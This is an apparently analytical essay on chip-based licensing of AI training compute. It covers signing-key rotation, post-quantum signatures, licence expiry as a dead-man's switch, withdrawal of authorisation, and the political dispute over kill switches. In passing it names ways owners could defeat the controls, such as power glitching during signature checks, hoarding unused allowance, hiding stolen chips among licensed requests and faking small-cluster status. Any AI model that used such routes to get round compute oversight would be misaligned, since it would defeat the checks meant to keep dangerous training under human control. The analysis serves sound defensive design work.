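The chip can keep a record of retired keys in antifuses. Each signatory would have three, one for each key it might retire. The designers could have the chip disable a signatory's first key when it receives a valid licence signed with the second. The signatories would all switch keys on an agreed date, and an owner who wanted to continue computing would have to accept the change. Chips in a warehouse would still accept the old keys, but this does no harm if the signatories have destroyed the old private keys.

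Petrie points out that a chip needs an external high-voltage source to write an antifuse, which an attacker might disable. A security block should therefore confirm that the antifuse is set before adding anything to its allowance. Spare keys also run out eventually, and if they all use the same algorithm, a mathematical discovery that breaks one will break the rest.

With a fixed root key and replaceable issuing keys, the spares don't have to be chosen in advance. Changing the issuing key takes only a new certificate, sent with each licence, and leaves the chip unchanged. The certificate adds a second signature check and about 128 bytes to each licence, so a chip with 1,000 blocks would receive 192 kilobytes per renewal instead of 64.

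Certificates usually have an end date, but Petrie's blocks have no clock to check it against. The signatories could number the certificates instead, and each block could record the highest number it has received. A new issuing key every month for five years would use 60 antifuses per signatory, far fewer than the 2,000 in one of Petrie's variants. Numbering works only for planned changes, because an owner who had secretly obtained the old issuing key would never load the new certificate.

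The root key's holders can also renew the secret without changing the public key. In the earlier example of a three-of-five threshold signature, the signatories hold the values f(1) to f(5) on a curve whose value at zero is the private key x. To refresh these shares, each signatory i chooses a random curve that is zero at zero,

gᵢ(z) = cᵢz + dᵢz²

and privately sends gᵢ(j) to each signatory j, who adds all five values to its old share. The new shares lie on the curve f + g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄ + g₅. Its value at zero is still x, so the chips continue to accept the group's signatures. But old shares do not combine with new ones, so a thief who steals one share this year and two next year learns nothing useful. States that prefer separate signatures could use the same method at home, among the agencies that share the national key. It depends on their destroying the old shares, because any three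 of those would still reveal x.

If each batch of chips has a different key, new keys come with new chips. If the factory introduced new keys every six months and each chip lasted five years, each of the five signatories would have to guard about 11 private keys at once, or 55 in all. A cluster bought over two years would need licences signed with four sets of keys. Using a different key for each batch limits how many chips depend on one key, but each key still has to last for more than five years.

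The most flexible option is the updatable signer list in FlexHEG, in which a separate guarantee processor supervises the AI chip. With enough approvals, the signatories could replace any key, or the whole algorithm, by issuing a file. To stop an owner from reinstalling an old list, the device would keep a version number in secure memory and reject any older list.

This flexibility needs writable memory and a general-purpose processor, which are harder to protect than fixed wiring. Petrie and Aarne warn that an attacker can make some devices accept unauthorised firmware by disturbing the chip's power supply while it checks a signature. If the signer list were in that firmware, the attacker could replace it with their own. The processor's security would therefore depend heavily on its tamper-proof enclosure.

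For a first generation of chips, the best combination is probably a root key in mask ROM, numbered certificates for the issuing keys, and a new root key with each new model. The signatories could then replace every secret key in daily use, but nobody could change who controls a chip already sold.

### Changing the DNS root key

ICANN has twice replaced the DNS root key, which other people's equipment trusts. DNS resolvers, the servers that look up internet addresses for users, store the public half of this key if they check signatures. ICANN cannot load a new key onto them, so it adds the new public key to a list that it signs with the old key. A resolver that supports automatic updates begins to trust the new key after seeing it on the list for 30 days. The wait gives ICANN time to notice if someone who stole the old key has added a key of their own.

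ICANN planned the first change of the root key for October 2017. A few months earlier, some resolvers had begun to report which root keys they trusted, and the reports were confusing. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) describes some resolvers that reported keys the root had never used. Others seemed to have the new key at one moment and only the old one at another, perhaps because several resolvers shared an internet address. ICANN postponed the change for a year.

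Verisign, which publishes the root zone, welcomed the delay in its statement *A Closer Look at Postponing of Root Zone KSK Rollover Decision* (CircleID, 2017). It saw no urgent cryptographic or operational need for a new key, and it treated the reports as a lower limit on what might break. The organisers used the year to contact software developers who had left the new key out of their products. Resolver operators were well prepared for the switch on 11 October 2018, according to ICANN's *The Recent KSK Rollover Summary and Next Steps* (2018).

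The second change came eight years after the first, much later than intended. Wessels and Arends describe an original plan for a three-year cycle, while APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026) gives the key a nominal life of five years. The pandemic disrupted the ceremonies, and the change of HSM supplier then forced ICANN to abandon a key it had generated in 2023.

IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* records that ICANN generated the replacement key in April 2024. According to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, the key appeared in the root zone on 11 January 2025, and resolvers with automatic updates should have begun to trust it on 10 February. The reports showed the expected jump that month. After about 500 days, more than 95% of the reporting resolvers had the new key. About 3.5% also still had the 2010 key, which ICANN had revoked in 2019.

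The root zone switched to the new key on 11 October 2026. Four days later ICANN said the change had gone as planned but that it was assessing reports of some affected systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* describes two of the failures users reported. An administrator said that mail servers running older versions of Ubuntu could no longer look up signed domains, so emails were stuck. An ASUS customer found that their router's firmware had only the old key. The public resolvers run by Google and Cloudflare worked normally.

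ICANN plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027 and delete it in April, three years after generating the new one. NIST suggests using a private signing key for at most three years. A licensing scheme that followed both ICANN's timetable and NIST's suggestion would have to start preparing each new key almost as soon as the previous one came into use.

A 95% success rate would also be a poor result for accelerators. If 5,000 of the 100,000 chips in the example cluster rejected the new key, the others would take 122 days to finish the run instead of 116, provided the software could continue without the missing chips. The router's owner can turn off signature checking or buy a cheap replacement, but an accelerator's owner must not be able to turn off the licence check. A chip that has only the old key therefore becomes useless when the signatories stop using that key.

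The resolvers' reports were also voluntary and reasonably honest, because their operators wanted the change to work. A chip owner might falsely report that 5,000 accelerators had missed the change and ask the signatories to keep signing with the old key. The signatories would need to inspect those chips before agreeing.

### Microsoft's expiring certificates

Microsoft had to replace keys in far more devices. Secure Boot relies on certificates that Microsoft issued in 2011 and PC makers install in the firmware. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* (2025) describes several layers of control, with the PC maker's Platform Key above the Key Enrollment Keys. Anyone who holds a Key Enrollment Key can edit the lists of permitted and forbidden start-up software.

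Microsoft's certificate for editing the lists expired on 24 June 2026, the one for other companies' start-up software on 27 June, and the one for Windows on 19 October. Microsoft had prepared replacements in 2023 and split one certificate in two, so that a PC can trust the software on an add-on card without also trusting every third-party program that starts an operating system.

Many PCs built since 2024 came with the new certificates, according to Microsoft's *Secure Boot playbook for certificates expiring in 2026*. Most others were to receive them through monthly Windows updates, though some also needed new firmware from the manufacturer. Unsupported PCs, including those running Windows 10 without paid or extended updates, would not get them, according to Pureinfotech's *Microsoft explains the security risks of Secure Boot certificates expiring in 2026*.

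Collins (2026) reported in *Watch out Windows users, a Secure Boot update has been blocked* that Microsoft blocked the update on some Windows 11 PCs in July because it was failing. The PCs at risk included older ones that could no longer get updates from their manufacturers. A licensing scheme could have the same difficulty if a chipmaker went bankrupt and nobody else could sign firmware for its chips.

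Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) says that PCs that missed the change still start normally and receive ordinary updates, but can no longer get new protections for the start-up process, including lists of software that Microsoft has stopped trusting. An employee of Microsoft (2026) called the dates "hard deadlines" in an online discussion, but added that the procedure for installing the new certificates would stay the same afterwards. Owners who missed the dates could therefore still install the certificates.

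This leniency suits PC owners, who have a reason to update because they lose protection if they don't. It would not suit a training licence, because an owner trying to evade the rules would be glad to stop receiving lists of withdrawn keys, especially if the hardware kept working. The signatories would have to make accelerators stop if they missed the deadline for the new key, and would then need a way to restart those whose owners had an innocent reason, such as a long shipping delay. Accepting the new key after the deadline, as Microsoft does, would solve this without reviving the old one.

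The service that delivers new keys also relies on keys, and these can expire. According to Microsoft's *Prepare for Windows Update certificate rotation in 2027* (2026), certificates that PCs use to recognise the genuine update service expire on 17 May and 19 June 2027, and some versions of Windows will need an administrator's attention before then. A PC that has been switched off for two years could be unable to contact the service that would repair it. Accelerators should therefore accept a new certificate from any source, including a storage device carried into the building, as long as the root key has signed it.

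### When a new key means a new signatory

ICANN still controlled the DNS root after both changes, and Microsoft replaced its old certificates with new ones of its own, so neither organisation lost power. A licensing scheme needs routine replacements like these too, but its members may also want to replace one signatory with another.

An accelerator cannot distinguish a replacement key that State C generated from one that a rival generated, if both are labelled "State C". In either case, a new public key replaces the old one in the accelerator's table of signers. Officials have to use a channel outside the chip to confirm who generated the key, as they do for passport keys with diplomatic pouches and printed hashes.

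Under a unanimity rule, a signatory can block its own replacement by refusing to sign. The rule also gives every state some control over the others' routine key maintenance. For example, if State A wants to retire an old key, State D could refuse to approve the new one until A makes a trade concession. A would then have to keep using a key it no longer trusts or stop signing. ICANN did not have to bargain with a hostile government to change the root key.

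The signatories could avoid this by letting each state replace its own key with a message signed by the old key alone. However, a thief with the old key could lock the state out in the same way. A waiting period like the one for the DNS would help, because the state could object before the change took effect. Petrie's blocks have no clocks, so they would have to measure the period by counting licences. At two licences a day, a count of 60 would take 30 days.

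Replacing a signatory against its will is harder. If a simple majority were enough, any three signatories could replace either of the other two. The chip could instead compare the old table with the new one to see which signatory is being replaced, ignore that signatory's signature, and require signatures from the other four. One dependable ally could then protect a state by refusing to sign, but a state without one could still be replaced if the other four agreed.

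This rule has to forbid shrinking the table. Otherwise four signatories could remove the fifth, three could remove the fourth, and two could remove the third, leaving two states in control of every chip. Even with the number fixed at five, the remaining signatories could fill each empty place with a friendly government. States that foresaw this would protect unpopular members for their own safety, so the table might hardly ever change.

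Some states may prefer mask ROM for this reason. A key that nobody can replace, which engineers regard as a weakness, guarantees a government that the others cannot vote it out. Signatories could negotiate a new membership list for each generation of accelerators, but chips already sold would keep the old one. If a new generation took over frontier work every three or four years, as Epoch AI's estimate suggests, an excluded state could reasonably hope to join within that time. However, a government that had left the agreement would keep its vote over the older chips for as long as they worked.

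It also matters who writes the update program. Aarne and Petrie consider letting each of two rival blocs design the protective enclosure for the other's chips, since each would want an enclosure the other could not open. They reject this arrangement for the guarantee processor, because a bloc could hide a flaw in the licensing mechanism and use it to restrict its rival's chips. The same danger applies to the program that changes the signer list. Aarne and Petrie suggest an open design process in which participants must justify each choice in detail, which would make a hidden flaw harder to introduce.

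### When the algorithm wears out

Replacing a key with another of the same kind does not help if the algorithm itself is broken. A sufficiently large quantum computer would break ECDSA, which Petrie's main design uses. In a draft transition plan published in November 2024 (IR 8547), NIST proposed deprecating the weaker versions of ECDSA and RSA after 2030 and disallowing both schemes after 2035. Those dates could move forward after the NSA's advisory of December 2026.

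Chips designed now could easily still be in use in 2035. Petrie and Aarne estimate that new security hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older accelerators in frontier development after the manufacturer starts work. A manufacturer that started in December 2026 would reach that point between the second half of 2030 and late 2034, and many of its chips would then remain in use for several more years. Putting only ECDSA in the first licensed accelerators therefore makes little sense.

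The main replacement, ML-DSA, has much larger signatures and keys. The following table compares ECDSA with ML-DSA-65, the middle of the three versions that NIST has standardised, for a chip with 1,000 security blocks.

| | ECDSA | ML-DSA-65 |
|---|---|---|
| One signature | 64 bytes | 3,309 bytes |
| One public key | 64 bytes | 1,952 bytes |
| One renewal for one chip | 64 kB | 3.3 MB |
| One renewal for 100,000 chips | 6.4 GB | 331 GB |
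| One day for the cluster, with two renewals and three signatures on each licence | 38 GB | 2 TB |

A data centre can handle this much traffic, since a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would deliver the two terabytes in under half an hour. Nearly all of the traffic is inbound, so it does not give a compromised chip more bandwidth to send data out secretly. The larger signatures would cause more trouble if the signatories delivered a month's licences on storage devices, because the 384 gigabytes calculated earlier would become 20 terabytes.

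Batch signing would remove most of the size difference between ECDSA and ML-DSA-65, because all the blocks can share the same three signatures and each needs only its own 27 hashes. A renewal for one chip would take about 864 kilobytes with ECDSA and 874 with ML-DSA-65.

The security blocks would have to grow. Storing a whole ML-DSA-65 signature in each block while checking it would take about 159,000 transistors in ordinary memory, at six transistors per bit. That is four times as many as Petrie's entire block. The public key would need about 16,000 more in mask ROM, though a designer could save most of that 16,000 by storing only a hash of the key and sending the key itself with each licence. A thousand blocks of 200,000 transistors would occupy only 0.25% of a chip the size of an H100, but Petrie's upper figure of 10,000 blocks would take 2.5%.

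Mathematical discoveries, like quantum computers, can weaken an algorithm while the chips that use it are still working. The discoveries that AI companies had disclosed by December 2026 already affect some systems in use. Using a different key for each batch of chips would add little protection if a discovery let an attacker break many keys with little more effort than breaking one.

Petrie proposes putting several kinds of security block in each chip. Every kind has to approve before the chip works properly, so a forger who can break ECDSA still can't get past the blocks that use ML-DSA. Rival groups of countries could choose one algorithm each, and each group would need to trust only its own. But the legitimate owner also needs a licence for every kind of block, so losing the private key for any one of them would stop the chip from working properly.

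One kind of block would use no cryptography. The factory would store 10,000 secret bits in each block and give the signatories a copy. To issue a licence, they would reveal the 50 bits selected by the block's random nonce. With monthly licences, Petrie allows for about 100 over five years, which would reveal at most half the secret. Somebody who had recorded all the revealed bits would then need roughly a year of guessing to unlock a block, if the block allowed one guess per second. No advance in mathematics would help an attacker, but licences would gradually use up the secret, and the signatories could not replenish it. If 1,000 blocks in each of the 100,000 accelerators worked this way, the signatories would also have to guard 125 gigabytes of secrets.

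The DNS root has used RSA since 2010 and has not yet changed its algorithm. According to Domain Brief, ICANN intends to generate an ECDSA key in 2027 and retire the RSA key in 2029. ICANN's security advisers support the move, partly because they consider a predictable process for changing algorithms essential to the root's long-term security (Hardaker, 2026, *SSAC Comments on Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover*). The plan predates the December announcement that raised doubts about elliptic curves, and ECDSA does not resist quantum computers anyway. IANA has scheduled the key ceremony for 30 April 2027, so ICANN still has almost five months to choose a different algorithm. A chipmaker that had already put ECDSA into its masks would have to make new chips to change algorithms.

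## Withdrawing authorisation

The signatories must be able to stop a training run they have already approved. Suppose that on day 40 of the 116-day run, safety testers find that the partly trained model can help people make biological weapons. Three of the five signatories want to stop the run, but the developer, which controls every cable into the building, disagrees.

### Four kinds of withdrawal

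The signatories can let a licence lapse by not renewing it, or cancel a run while its licence is still valid. They can block particular chips, such as stolen ones. They can also remove a signatory, so that its signature no longer counts. Only some of these measures work on a chip that its owner has disconnected from all outside communication.

| Act | What the chip has to know | Can an offline chip enforce it? |
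|---|---|---|
| Letting a licence lapse | How much of its allowance is left | Yes, without any message |
| Cancelling a run early | That the signatories have changed their minds | No, it continues until the allowance runs out |
| Blocking a chip | Nothing, if the signatories recognise its requests and refuse them | Yes, once the allowance runs out |
| Removing a signatory | The new list of signers | No, it still accepts the old key |

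Moving a chip locks it, which makes a stolen chip easier to block. In Petrie's design, the allowance returns to zero whenever the power goes off, so a thief who unplugs an accelerator needs a new licence before it will work again. The signatories can refuse if they know which chip the request is for. A random nonce doesn't identify the chip, so a dishonest operator could mix the stolen chip's requests with its own. But if the operator has 100,000 chips and the signatories issue licences for exactly that many, it has to leave one of its own idle for every stolen chip it gets licensed.

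A government could also report chips as lost and keep using them. Aarne and Petrie call this the "missing chips problem". They suggest that if the loss is genuine, the government could help restore trust by letting others verify that the missing chips get no more licences. Unless someone has switched them off, the chips could still use what remains of their current licences. With a fresh 30-day licence, 5,000 missing accelerators could do another 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

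Someone has to notice when chips go missing. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, points out that the House committee's version of the Chip Security Act allows "periodic" inspections, which an owner can prepare for. Inspections at random times or with very little notice would work better.

### Why permission has to expire

An "off" signal cannot reliably reach a chip that is in an unknown place, physically shielded and disconnected from the internet. Petrie's design therefore stops the chip unless its authorisation is renewed, as a deadman's handle stops a train if the driver lets go. Each security block subtracts one from its allowance for every operation it authorises, and disables the chip's essential logic when the allowance reaches zero. The signatories do not have to find the owner to withdraw authorisation, because the owner has to contact them to renew it.

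Renewal is also the only time the owner wants to receive a message, so the signatories can use it to send other requirements and notices with the new licence. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each licence could state the oldest firmware version it will work with, so an owner with older firmware would have to update it to keep computing. Licences could also include notices about retired keys.

When an allowance is measured in operations, the owner can secretly leave chips idle and save up the unused operations, as Petrie and Aarne mention in a footnote. If the example cluster collected full licences for a year but ran only half the time, it would save 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP, more than enough for the whole run without further approval. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring reports of chip use. A simpler remedy would be to have each licence refill the allowance to a fixed maximum instead of adding to it.

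A secure clock would also prevent an owner from saving up unused days, because they would pass whether or not the chip was running. FlexHEG relies on a clock to determine when its rules expire. But the clock needs power when the chip is off, and it needs protection from an owner who would benefit from slowing it down. Petrie's blocks avoid both problems by counting operations, and a refillable maximum suits them better than a clock. For simplicity, the calculations below treat a licence as a number of days at full speed.

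### What happened to revocation on the web

Engineers spent years trying to make revocation work on the web. If someone steals a website's private key, the certificate authority that issued the site's certificate is supposed to revoke it. Browsers originally checked for revocation either by downloading a list of revoked certificates or by querying the authority's server about each certificate they encountered.

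Lists of revoked web certificates grew too long to download often. Online checks slowed web pages and revealed to the certificate authority which sites people were visiting. When the authority's server didn't respond, browsers usually accepted the certificate anyway, because a single broken server could have made thousands of legitimate websites unreachable. This made the check nearly useless against a serious attacker, since anyone able to impersonate a bank on a network could usually block the check too.

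Browser makers now send out compact lists of revoked certificates themselves. Let's Encrypt, the largest certificate authority, closed its online service for checking revocation in August 2025. The industry now also relies more on expiry. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where browser makers and certificate authorities set rules, voted to cut the maximum life of a website's certificate. The limit fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029.

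An accelerator can be stricter than a browser and treat a missing response as a refusal, because the licence check's designers are willing to let a cluster stand idle. But 47 days is far too long for training, because the example cluster could do 4.1 × 10^26 FLOP in that time, about two fifths of the run.

Website owners can also tolerate short-lived certificates because renewal is automatic and refusals are rare. If one authority refuses, the owner can apply to another. A developer whose licence needs signatures from three of five states has no other authority to apply to once three of them refuse.

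### How much training a late stop allows

If a cluster computes at a rate R and its licence has a time t left when the signatories decide to stop, it can do another R × t operations. The worst moment to decide is just after a renewal. The example cluster computes 10^20 FLOP per second, which gives the following figures:

| Licence length | Most computing left after a decision to stop | Share of the run | Licences needed for 116 days |
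|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 0.4% | 232 |
| 1 day | 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP | 0.9% | 116 |
| 7 days | 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP | 6% | 17 |
| 30 days | 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP | 26% | 4 |
| 90 days | 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP | 78% | 2 |

After a decision to withdraw authorisation, a one-day licence leaves the developer able to use less than 10^25 FLOP, the amount of training compute at which the EU places extra duties on a model's developer. A 30-day licence can leave 26 times that threshold. If withdrawal decisions come at random times during a licence's term, the average amount left is half the maximum in each case.

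By day 40, when the testers raise the alarm, the training run has used 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. A monthly licence that began on day 30 has 20 days left, so the developer could increase that total by half after the signatories had decided to stop the run.

The signatories' delays can matter more than the length of the licence. Suppose three states take ten days to agree that the run should end, and an automatic service renews one-day licences in the meantime. The cluster could then do up to 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP after the testers' report. Shortening the licences to 12 hours would cut that by 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP, while reaching agreement in five days would cut it by ten times as much.

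The states could shorten the argument by giving each state the right to pause any run once, for up to three days. They would have to write this right into their treaty, since the chip can't distinguish a pause from an ordinary delay. An unjustified pause would set the developer back by up to 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, under 3% of the run, which seems acceptable if it lets whichever state sees the danger first act on it.

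Stopping the chips does not delete the model, because developers regularly save copies of it during training. A developer could continue training from the last copy on chips that don't need licences, or load that copy onto licensed chips and describe the work as a new, smaller project.

Petrie and Aarne propose a partial defence against splitting a large run into stages, for accelerators supervised by a guarantee processor. A cluster could load large amounts of outside data only after an auditor confirmed having seen the data's hash some months earlier. If the chips stopped every run at 10^26 FLOP and the wait was three months, a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10^27 in stages. Petrie's simpler security blocks could not enforce this, because they count operations without identifying their purpose.

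### Outages and isolated data centres

Petrie and Aarne note that short licences, which need frequent renewal, bring new rules into force sooner but make more work for the people who run the chips. Short licences also leave less time to repair a broken connection.

Suppose each licence fills the allowance to seven days and the cluster renews every day. The cluster can then keep training through a six-day outage. But a developer whom the signatories refuse can also train for up to seven more days, because the chip receives no new licence in either case. Each extra day of outage protection allows a refused developer another 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

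Short licences are usually better for training. If licences last one day, the cluster renews twice a day and the connection fails for three days, the cluster stands idle for about two and a half days. It can make up the lost time later, which is about 2% of the run's computing time, but nobody can undo the extra training that a longer licence would allow a dangerous model. Chips that only run finished models should have longer licences, because a hospital that depends on an AI system cannot wait two days for a repair.

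Some data centres, especially military ones, have no outside connection, so a courier would have to carry the chips' requests out and bring the licences back. If the courier came weekly, each licence would have to last perhaps ten days to allow for a missed flight or a long check at the gate. The chips could therefore perform up to 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP after a decision to stop.

An HSM inside the data centre could release a monthly budget in half-day portions, which would combine short licences with protection from outages as long as the HSM stayed connected to the signatories. If the developer cut the connection, an order to stop would never reach the HSM, and it would go on releasing portions until the month's budget was gone. With a budget of 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, the worst case is the same as with a 30-day licence. The HSM should therefore stop releasing portions if it hasn't received a message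 from the signatories for a few days, so that its own authority also expires unless they renew it.

### Refusal as a weapon

Short licences give more power to anyone who refuses to sign for the wrong reasons. If three allied states want a trade concession from a fourth, they can stop signing licences for its developers. Diplomats might have weeks to settle the dispute before the developers' clusters go idle if licences last 30 days, but at most a day if licences last one day.

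The majority extension that keeps FlexHEG's rules in force is open to the same misuse. Aarne and Petrie give the example of three approvers, two of whom could refuse an extension and make demands of the third. They also mention, more sympathetically, that some states could use the threat to win a fairer share of AI's benefits or stricter safety rules. The chip would stop whatever the reason for the refusal, so it can't protect anyone from a refusal made in bad faith.

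Aarne and Petrie would limit the whole system to genuine threats to international security, and suggest that states write protections against abuse into their laws or even constitutions. These protections would help a company in a dispute with its own government, but would do little for a company that a foreign government had refused, because that government's courts would interpret its constitution.

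A lock based on location would be harder to use against a single company. Aarne and Petrie describe chips that work only while they can verify that they are close to an authorised "landmark" server. A chip can do this by timing the server's reply to a signal. Because nothing travels faster than light, a reply within a millisecond proves that the server is at most 150 kilometres away. Whoever runs the server can shut down all these chips in the area by switching it off, but cannot single out one chip. An isolated data centre would need its own server inside the building.

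Users could also make the "binding commitments" that Petrie and colleagues propose, in which the owner of a FlexHEG device locks it to a set of rules and cannot cancel them for a fixed time. Rivals can verify the commitment and make the same one. If everyone promises to renew well before the end date, the others can treat a missed renewal as a warning that somebody may be about to leave.

Under this arrangement the developer doesn't need a signature, so nobody can blackmail it by withholding one, but it also means nobody can stop a run that obeys the agreed rules and turns out to be dangerous. On day 40 in the example, the signatories could only ask the developer to stop, or put pressure on its government.

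The least forceful option is to have chips report what they do without letting anyone switch them off. If a state broke the agreement, the others would retaliate by other means, probably including breaking it themselves. Aarne and Petrie think such an agreement would probably be more stable than one in which the chips enforce the rules. If the chips enforced the rules, a state that had secretly found a way around them could get ahead while its rivals were still restricted. With reporting alone, the rivals could respond at once.

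A simplified version of their calculation shows why states might keep such a promise. Let each of two blocs value the present balance of power at 1, winning an AI race at 1.5, and both losing and catastrophe at 0. The bloc that breaks the agreement first has a 75% chance of winning, unless the race ends in a catastrophe, which has probability c. Its expected value is

0.75 × 1.5 × (1 − c)

This is less than 1 if c is above about 11%, so both blocs do better by keeping the agreement. Aarne and Petrie put the threshold at about 10%. They add that enforced rules would be safer if a state could gain a decisive advantage within hours of breaking its promise, which they thought implausible in April 2025. The case for a start switch is stronger if response times have become that short, or if states value victory at much more than 1.5.

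### Computing that nobody can withdraw

A compromise between enforcement and reporting would let signatories withdraw permission for large runs but leave everyone a minimum set of permissions that no one can take away. The "baseline ruleset" in FlexHEG is the most developed version. Aarne and Petrie suggest that it include two kinds of permission. A device could run anything if it confirmed that it was in a small cluster with a slow connection to the outside. It could also always run work that certain authorities had once approved, such as answering questions with a model they considered safe.

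This minimum is hard to set. Petrie and Aarne warn that a generous one would leave little to govern, while a very small one would be almost the same as none. The simplest approach is to slow every chip. In RAND's Offline Licensing scheme, chips without a licence fall to 1% of their normal performance. At that speed the example cluster would need 32 years for 10^27 FLOP, but it could still train a 10^25 FLOP model in 116 days. A cluster ten times larger could train that model in under 12 days.

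Limiting the size of the cluster avoids this. If the baseline allowed groups of up to 256 accelerators to run at full speed, one group would need 124 years for 10^27 FLOP and about 15 months for 10^25, however many other chips its owner had. A university could do a good deal of research with one group. But the example cluster could form 390 such groups, and better methods for training one model across slow connections would weaken the limit every year. Ansari lists distributed training among the main threats to all regulation based on computing power.

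The signatories could not respond by tightening the limit, because an irrevocable promise stays in force even if it contains a mistake. If an owner found a way to make 100,000 chips falsely report that they were in groups of 256, the flaw would remain for the life of the hardware. Petrie and Aarne note that the signatories could repair it only with the users' cooperation, and the users who had discovered the flaw would be the least likely to cooperate. Similarly, if a model that the authorities had declared safe later proved useful for cyberattacks, the chips would still run it.

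A baseline that expired after, say, five years would limit the harm. It would also turn the bill of rights into a very long licence, and states that joined because of the guarantee might feel cheated. The signatories could instead change the baseline with each new generation of chips and leave existing chips alone. That would keep the promise to current owners, but a baseline with a serious flaw could then stay in use for years.

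### How states have reacted to outside control

Governments have experience responding to foreigners who could switch off their technology. In February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion began, Ukraine asked ICANN to remove Russia's national domains, including .ru, from the internet's directory and to shut down the root servers in Russia. ICANN refused within days, saying that it could not disconnect a country on its own authority and that its role was to keep the internet working, whatever the provocation.

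ICANN protected its reputation for neutrality by leaving Russia's entries unchanged. A licence signatory cannot stay neutral by doing nothing, because the cluster stops unless it signs, and signing approves the run. A government at war would ask its allies among the signatories to stop signing for the enemy, and they could comply without taking any visible action.

Expiry did put pressure on Russia in another way. After Western governments imposed sanctions, many Russian websites could no longer renew their certificates with Western authorities. In March 2022 Russia set up its own certificate authority and offered sites free replacements. Russian browsers such as Yandex's accepted them, but the main Western browsers did not, so many users had to change browser or install the Russian root certificate themselves.

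Russia could do this because computer owners can choose which authorities their machines trust, a choice they would not have with an accelerator whose root key is built into its wiring. A state that lost its licences would have to defeat the licence check on the chips it had, smuggle in others or make its own, and the threat of this gives states a reason to start on all three early. The scheme therefore works best on states that have no other source of good chips, which are also the states with the most to fear from joining.

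China objected to even the possibility of such control. On 31 July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. According to Fortune (2025), the regulator was concerned that outsiders could track the chip and turn it off remotely, and it demanded an explanation and documents. In a statement quoted by TRT World (2025), it pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips, and said US experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking and "remote shutdown" was already mature. Nvidia told reporters that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely.

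The regulator's suspicion is compatible with Nvidia's denial. CNAS wrote in 2024 that chips from Nvidia and its competitors already had much of what on-chip governance needs. The manufacturer of a chip with secure boot and signed firmware could probably add an off switch in an update, even if the chip has none now. A government that depends on such chips therefore has reason to worry about future firmware, even if it believes what the manufacturer says about the current version.

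### The dispute over kill switches

A few days later, Nvidia argued publicly in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its chips neither have nor should have switches that let someone disable them remotely without the user's knowledge and consent.

A post by Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., named CT scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems among the equipment that depends on the company's chips. He wrote it while some American lawmakers were asking for more control over exported chips. A news report quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* said the Chip Security Act, as introduced, left room for remote kill switches.

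PC Perspective's *NVIDIA Says No To Backdoors In Their Hardware* (2025) summarises Nvidia's other arguments. The company cited the Clipper chip as a warning about controls built into hardware. It rejected the comparison with software that finds or wipes a lost phone, because the phone's owner can choose whether to enable it. It also argued that a company can patch a flaw in software but not one in fixed circuits.

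The point about patching is a strong objection to Petrie's design, because its security comes largely from circuits that nobody can change. If attackers found a way to make the blocks reject genuine licences, they could disable working chips, and the owners might have to replace them. Petrie lists preventing this among his security goals, but the design may not achieve it.

The point about consent is weaker, because supporters want a check that buyers know about before they pay. CNAS compares this check with the product licences that unlock commercial software. CNAS would use such controls mainly on specialised data-centre chips, which would leave out most of the scanners and traffic systems on Nvidia's list. Aarne and Petrie also want no enforcement in personal devices.

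They also argue that governments which come to see AI as comparable to nuclear technology will impose some oversight anyway, and that shared controls in the chips could be more private and more open than what a single government would choose. This is persuasive if the alternative is a ban on exports. A country that can buy chips with a licence check is probably better off than one that can't buy any, and CNAS suggests rewarding chipmakers for added security with better access to foreign markets. However, it also notes that governments need not use the features as soon as they are in place. Planners may find that convenient, but a foreign buyer will see that someone else can decide to start using them later.

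Nvidia has since accepted more tracking. According to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026), the company will require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI computing) outside the United States to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence. The tool verifies the identity and location of Nvidia's products so that the US Commerce Department can audit them. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Nvidia's chief executive said the tool would help detect and prevent smuggling but that no company could stop smuggling alone.

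Jensen Huang conceded at a Senate hearing on 3 December that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, signalled support for a group of bills that would further restrict chip sales to China (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). Members of his committee want the bills included in the annual defence bill.

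Nvidia can use tracking to see which chips have stopped reporting, and can then refuse to sell their owner any more, but the missing chips continue to work. Supporters of licensing would make those chips stop working as well. China's regulator suspected that Nvidia's chips could be disabled in this way, and Nvidia says its chips should not have that capability.

### What a refused developer could do

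The proposals contain little about appeals. Petrie's paper treats how authorities should decide as out of scope. Yet a developer could lose the use of 100,000 accelerators because an official misread a test result, or because a rival's government wanted to slow it down.

A national court could order its own government to sign, but that would produce only one of the three signatures a licence needs. Foreign governments would probably ignore the order. The signatories would therefore need a joint appeals panel, and they would have to agree in advance to follow its rulings, because the chips could not enforce them.

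The panel would have to work quickly. During a 60-day appeal, the developer would lose 5.2 × 10^26 FLOP of computation, over half the run. If an accelerator rents for $2 an hour, the developer would also lose $4.8 million a day on the idle cluster, or $288 million over the appeal. A developer with a good case might give in long before the panel ruled.

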